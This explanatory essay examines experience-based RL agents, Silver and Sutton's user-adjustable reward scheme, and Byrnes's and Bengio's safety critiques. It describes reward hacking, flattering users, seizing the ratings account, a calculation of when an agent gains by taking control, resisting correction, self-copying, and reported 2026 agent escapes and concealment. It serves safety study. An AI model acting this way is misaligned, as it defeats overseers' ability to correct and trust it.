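David Silver is trying the more radical option, starting from nothing, at his London company, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They describe a "superlearner" that learns everything, from basic motor skills to scientific discoveries, by acting in a world built to teach it. They think it could rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go further.

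The company has money and experienced staff for the attempt. Kahn reported that its $1.1 billion seed round was the largest ever in Europe and valued it at $5 billion. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, also invested, citing Silver's aim of building agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that in June the company chose Google Cloud and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for its computing. Three of the six cofounders who joined by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which needed human games.

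A world designed for teaching could solve the problem of a learner never earning a reward. Its designers can begin with tasks that a random learner sometimes completes and make them harder as it improves, much as self-play does in Go. This approach still depends on human knowledge, because people have to decide what the world contains and which lessons come first. Javed raised the same objection to synthetic data in general, asking who would generate it if a company's engineers went on holiday. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. Human text would do little to help such a drone, and a simulator would help only if experts had already worked out how echoes behave.

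Starting from nothing also makes it harder to learn human language. A learner might invent a way of communicating with copies of itself, but it could not learn that "dog" means a dog in a world without English speakers. To work with people, it would eventually have to learn from them, which Silver and Sutton's account of experience allows.

News coverage up to September 2026 describes the company's funding, hardware and staff but reports no research results. The evidence for the idea that a general agent can do without human text therefore still comes mainly from board games.

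## Where an experience-based agent's goals come from, and the safety question

A transition model predicts what an action will lead to, but it contains no preference among the results. For example, the prediction that a fire alarm will empty a building is equally useful to an agent rewarded for getting people to safety and to one rewarded for keeping the corridors quiet. A learner that starts without human examples, like the one Ineffable Intelligence plans, has no human habits to copy, so its goals have to come from its reward.

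### Sutton on reward and goals

Sutton told Patel that "the reward function is arbitrary". A chess player's reward is winning, a squirrel's may have to do with nuts, and animals in general avoid pain and seek pleasure. Reinforcement learning works the same way whichever reward the designer picks. This makes it general, but the designer can't use it to determine which reward is safe.

Sutton would add a reward for the agent's increasing understanding of its environment. He gave no formula for this reward, and the choice matters. An agent rewarded for being surprised could watch random dots on a screen forever, because it would never learn to predict them. An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error would earn nothing from the dots. If its average error on an unfamiliar machine fell from 2.0 to 0.5, it would earn 1.5 in total and then have to learn something else to earn more.

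Reward is central for Sutton because he ties intelligence to goals. He favours a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He therefore would not accept next-token prediction as a goal. Patel then said that the model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that developers, in a way, give such systems the goal of finding a proof. The two disagree about networks trained only on text, but both accept that a system trained on mathematics can have a goal.

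The dispute reflects a real difference between a loss and a reward, although both are numbers that a training program uses to adjust weights. The loss on a finished text depends only on the network's predictions, whereas a reward depends on what the agent's actions do to its environment. Training on reward therefore favours networks that change the environment in rewarded ways. Sutton wants agents to have this ability, and safety researchers worry about it.

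### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton suggest that one simple reward, pursued well enough in a complex environment, might produce broad intelligence. They accept that it would not produce an assistant that people can steer, so they sketch a reward that changes with its user:

1. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter or learning Spanish.
2. A neural network, the reward function, receives the agent's exchanges with the user and measurements from the world. It combines the relevant ones into a single number. For Spanish it might use exam results, and for other goals error rates or energy consumption.
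3. The agent learns by reinforcement learning to increase that number.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the reward function accordingly.

Suppose a fitness assistant receives data from the user's watch. Its reward is

r = w₁ × extra steps per day (in thousands) + w₂ × extra hours of sleep + w₃ × fall in resting heart rate

All three weights start at 1. The assistant compares two plans, with invented figures for their effects.

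| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs late in the evening | +8,000 | −1 hour | −2 beats | 9 | 4 |
| Morning walks and earlier nights | +3,000 | +0.5 hours | −3 beats | 6.5 | 9 |

The assistant recommends the evening runs. After two weeks the user reports exhaustion, and training raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 6. The assistant now gets more reward for recommending the walks.

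Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current weights. At the upper level, training adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy satisfies the user as much as possible. The watch takes readings all day and the user responds only occasionally, so a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning.

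### Three claims about safety

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. For example, an agent that works alone for months gives people fewer chances to intervene. But they also expect learning from experience to bring three safety benefits.

An experience-based agent can adapt to problems such as broken hardware or a pandemic, and it could recognise that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. It uses perception and its transition model to recognise distress, but it will act on that only if its reward counts distress as bad. With the weights in the example, the assistant could correctly predict that the user will be miserable and still recommend the plan.

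People can also correct the reward gradually. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton argue that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened. They compare this to the way people adjust the goals they set for one another, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee perfect alignment between the agent's goals and what people want.

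Finally, physical experiments take time, which may slow AI's self-improvement. A new drug still has to go through trials, however quickly an AI designs it. The argument is sound for medicine but much weaker for work done on computers, where an agent often gets results in seconds. Silver and Sutton's own example, AlphaProof, needed only a proof checker for feedback. AI research is also largely done on computers, although training large models takes time and hardware.

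### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on agents with learned models and value functions, replied on the forum LessWrong in April 2025. He agreed that agents could become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. But he argued that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent safe, and that the two-level scheme does not solve the problem.

The upper level of the scheme rewards the agent for the user's approval. An agent with a good transition model will learn what produces approval, and good advice is only one way to get it. The fitness assistant could flatter the user or ask for a rating only after the user has slept well. If it were capable enough, it could take over the account that stores the ratings.

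When developers notice such behaviour, they usually change the reward or the environment and train again. Byrnes expects this to work for a while and then fail suddenly, because a sufficiently good planner will foresee that its developers may switch it off or change it, and will plan around them as it would around any other obstacle.

A simple calculation shows how the change could be sudden. Suppose honest advice earns an average rating of 7 out of 10 each week, while an agent that controls the ratings can enter 10 every week. With a discount factor of 0.99, the honest policy is worth 7/(1 − 0.99) = 700 and control of the ratings is worth 1,000. If an attempt to take control succeeds with probability q, and the user switches the agent off when it fails, the attempt is worth 1,000q. An agent with a 20 percent chance of success does better by being honest, so tests at that stage would find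 only good behaviour. Once its chance passes 70 percent, it does better by trying to take control, although nobody has changed its reward.

The calculation assumes that the agent values the ratings themselves, but Byrnes points out that it may not. An agent judges a plan before acting by using its value function, which it has learned only from past experience. Many people avoid a drug that would feel rewarding because they don't want to become addicted. An agent might likewise refuse to tamper with its ratings because it has come to value the user's fitness. But some people go further and take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward. An agent that did something similar could resist its developers' corrections. The temporal-difference error would normally correct a bad value estimate, but it arrives only after the action, which is too late if the agent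 has already copied itself to a computer its developers don't control.

Byrnes also argues that the user's feedback can only choose among the rewards that the scheme allows. If the reward function combines 100 signals, and an agent that pursued any combination of them hard enough would be dangerous, a better way of choosing the combination doesn't help. He supports this with examples, such as an assistant that forces its user to exercise, but has not proved that every combination would be dangerous. He thinks a safe reward probably exists. His reply shows that Silver and Sutton's scheme relies on people being able to see what the agent is doing and still change it.

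### Evidence from trained agents

*Reward hacking* is when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. It happens because most rewards are stand-ins for something else. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives the examples of user ratings for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code. The report, from MIRI, an institute that has long warned about advanced AI, finds that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways, that they increasingly cheat on tests, and that they also cheat outside tests. Models may also cheat more severely when easier routes are blocked. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

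A finished model's cheating does not prove that its reward taught it to cheat. Byrnes made this point in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* when people described the lies of OpenAI's model o3 as reward hacking. A model in use generally receives no reward, so anyone making that claim would have to show that lying earned reward during training. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments that followed models through training in deliberately flawed environments. In some environments, including one in which models graded themselves, the models found an exploit by chance, earned reward for it and then used it more and more. Where the reward was a poor stand-in for the intended goal from the start, cheating earned reward immediately and became the dominant approach.

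A reward that measures real consequences, as Silver and Sutton might say theirs would, can still give a false reading. A step counter measures real steps, but it also counts steps when somebody shakes it. Silver and Sutton list error rates among their grounded signals, and a program's test results are a signal of the same kind.

The claim that people can correct rewards gradually has some support. Cursor's engineers corrected their coding agent's reward twice, though the exploits they fixed were visible in the agent's ordinary behaviour.

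More serious incidents followed in 2026, when agents broke out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, discusses these incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). The agents' behaviour is closer to what Byrnes predicts, because gradual correction depends on noticing the problem.

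Bengio thinks reinforcement learning and human text both contributed to self-preserving and power-seeking behavior in AI. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that plans well may pursue them without being told to. People also write a great deal about survival and power, and a language model learns to imitate that writing. He thinks models tend to flatter users because they are trained on human approval, the same signal that Silver and Sutton put at the upper level of their scheme.

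None of this directly tests the agents Silver and Sutton have in mind, because the models in these incidents had learned from human text first. The evidence makes it hard to believe that better measurements alone will prevent reward hacking, but it does not show that an agent will inevitably escape correction.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio's alternative is to build a system that predicts and explains but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers are. The paper calls the first part a world model, though it would cover far more than the results of the system's own actions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) explains that agency depends on intelligence,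 goals and the ability to affect the world. They plan to increase intelligence and limit the other two.

Bengio shares Sutton's worry about systems that only imitate what people say, but his solution is to change how text is presented to the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes first turning every text into a statement about who said what. For example, "Reinstalling the package fixes the error" would become "a forum user wrote that reinstalling the package fixes the error". The predictor would then have to estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why somebody wrote it.

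Suppose the predictor starts with even odds that reinstalling works. If it works, 70 percent of users who try it will report success, and if it doesn't, 40 percent will, because the error sometimes goes away by itself. Each independent report of success multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. After three such reports, the odds that reinstalling works are about 5.4 to 1, or 84 percent, and the chance that the next user who tries it will report success is 65 percent. An ordinary text predictor is trained to produce the 65 percent figure, while Bengio's would estimate both probabilities separately.

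The predictor would train on a fixed dataset, and the effects of its answers would never influence that training run. If people later observed those effects, they could add the observations to a new predictor's training data. The table compares this with Sutton's design.

| | Sutton's agent | Bengio's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours | Actions that lead to reward | Accurate explanations of fixed data |
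| New observations | Change the weights immediately | Wait for the next training run |
| Memory from one moment to the next | A state that the agent keeps updating | None between questions |
| Choice of actions | The agent's policy | People, or a separate program with safety checks |

Sutton told Patel that a system "just sitting there predicting" has no real goal, which to him means it isn't intelligent. Bengio wants a predictor with no stake in what happens, because it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

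A network trained this way could still turn out to be dangerous by accident. Bengio and Richardson's team prove a bound on the probability:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training losses, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training raised the share at most a hundredfold, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or C. The team argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because training never rewards such coordination. The inequality is proved, but its usefulness depends on these two arguments.

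The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It gives only requirements for turning texts into statements about who said what, not a finished method. The work offers a design and a conditional safety argument, but it does not test a large working system. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the design, has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

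### From predictor back to agent

Most customers want AI systems that do things. Bengio's first proposal for meeting this demand is to use the predictor as a guardrail for other agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate program allows the action only if the predicted risk is below a set limit. The 2026 design measures that risk as the increase in the log-odds of harm compared with doing nothing. If the probability of harm is 2 percent with the patch and 0.5 percent without it, the increase is about 1.4, so a limit of 1 would block the patch.

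The predictor could also become part of an agent. The 2025 proposal describes how someone could misuse it this way, by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, and feeding the results back in. More recently, Bengio has come to believe that the predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. But the 2026 safety proof does not cover agents built around the predictor, and somebody would again have to specify such an agent's goal. Wiblin adds that critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

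### Whether anyone has to act

A predictor used to make decisions has to predict the effects of actions, and records alone may not be enough to determine them. The two hospitals had identical records, even though the drug helped patients at one and harmed them at the other. A predictor that assigns equal probability to help and harm should report this and should not recommend a treatment.

The system could also suggest how to find out, by proposing a trial that assigned the drug by coin toss. Doctors would run the trial, and the result would enter the data for the next predictor. The 2025 proposal would use the system's probabilities to design such experiments, without training the system by reinforcement learning.

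A predictor can learn from people's actions, as Dreamer 4 did, but somebody has to take those actions. Leaving this to people is slower. A software agent can try thousands of commands on a machine in the time it takes to plan one clinical trial, and it can choose each command to test something it is unsure of.

This matters for safety as well as performance, because a guardrail is most useful for unusual and dangerous actions, which are rare in any record and which nobody should try just to collect data. The networks trained on the shortest taxi routes had similar trouble with detours. Bengio's predictor is supposed to give uncertain predictions for unusual actions, and the guardrail could then block them. It would also block some harmless actions, so people might be tempted to raise the risk limit.

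### Human text as an aid to oversight

Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly kind because next-token training turns what people write directly into what the model does, so the model picks up ordinary human decency along with everything else. An agent that learned only from reward could learn about human kindness without becoming kind. He expects such an agent to be indifferent to people unless its reward trains it to care about them, and he is trying to work out how the human brain makes kindness rewarding. In *Foom & Doom 2* he adds that developers will write these rewards in code, which is a poor way to express what they mean.

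Bengio emphasises that human text also contains deception and self-preservation. The two views are compatible, since people write about both kindness and betrayal. An agent that starts from human text acquires a familiar mixture of tendencies, and later training on rewards can strengthen the bad ones.

Sutton is less concerned with shaping an agent's values. When Patel proposed giving AI robust values, as parents try to do with their children, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone accepts. He thinks AI or technologically enhanced people will inevitably take over from humanity as it is now. He encourages people to view this positively and wants any change to be voluntary. He does see a risk in how AI systems might share knowledge, because an agent that copied what another had learned into its own mind could also copy hidden goals.

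The case for text is stronger for reasoning, because people can read a language model's written steps and sometimes catch it planning to cheat. Silver and Sutton expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, and acknowledge that this could make the agents harder to interpret. DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed an early sign of this when it mixed languages in its reasoning.

Readable reasoning can still mislead if the written steps are not the ones that produced the answer. Bengio's design would require the predictor to state its explanations in ordinary sentences, give each a probability, and calculate the answer from them. Bengio and Richardson's team accept that the network could still encode beliefs that don't appear in its explanations.
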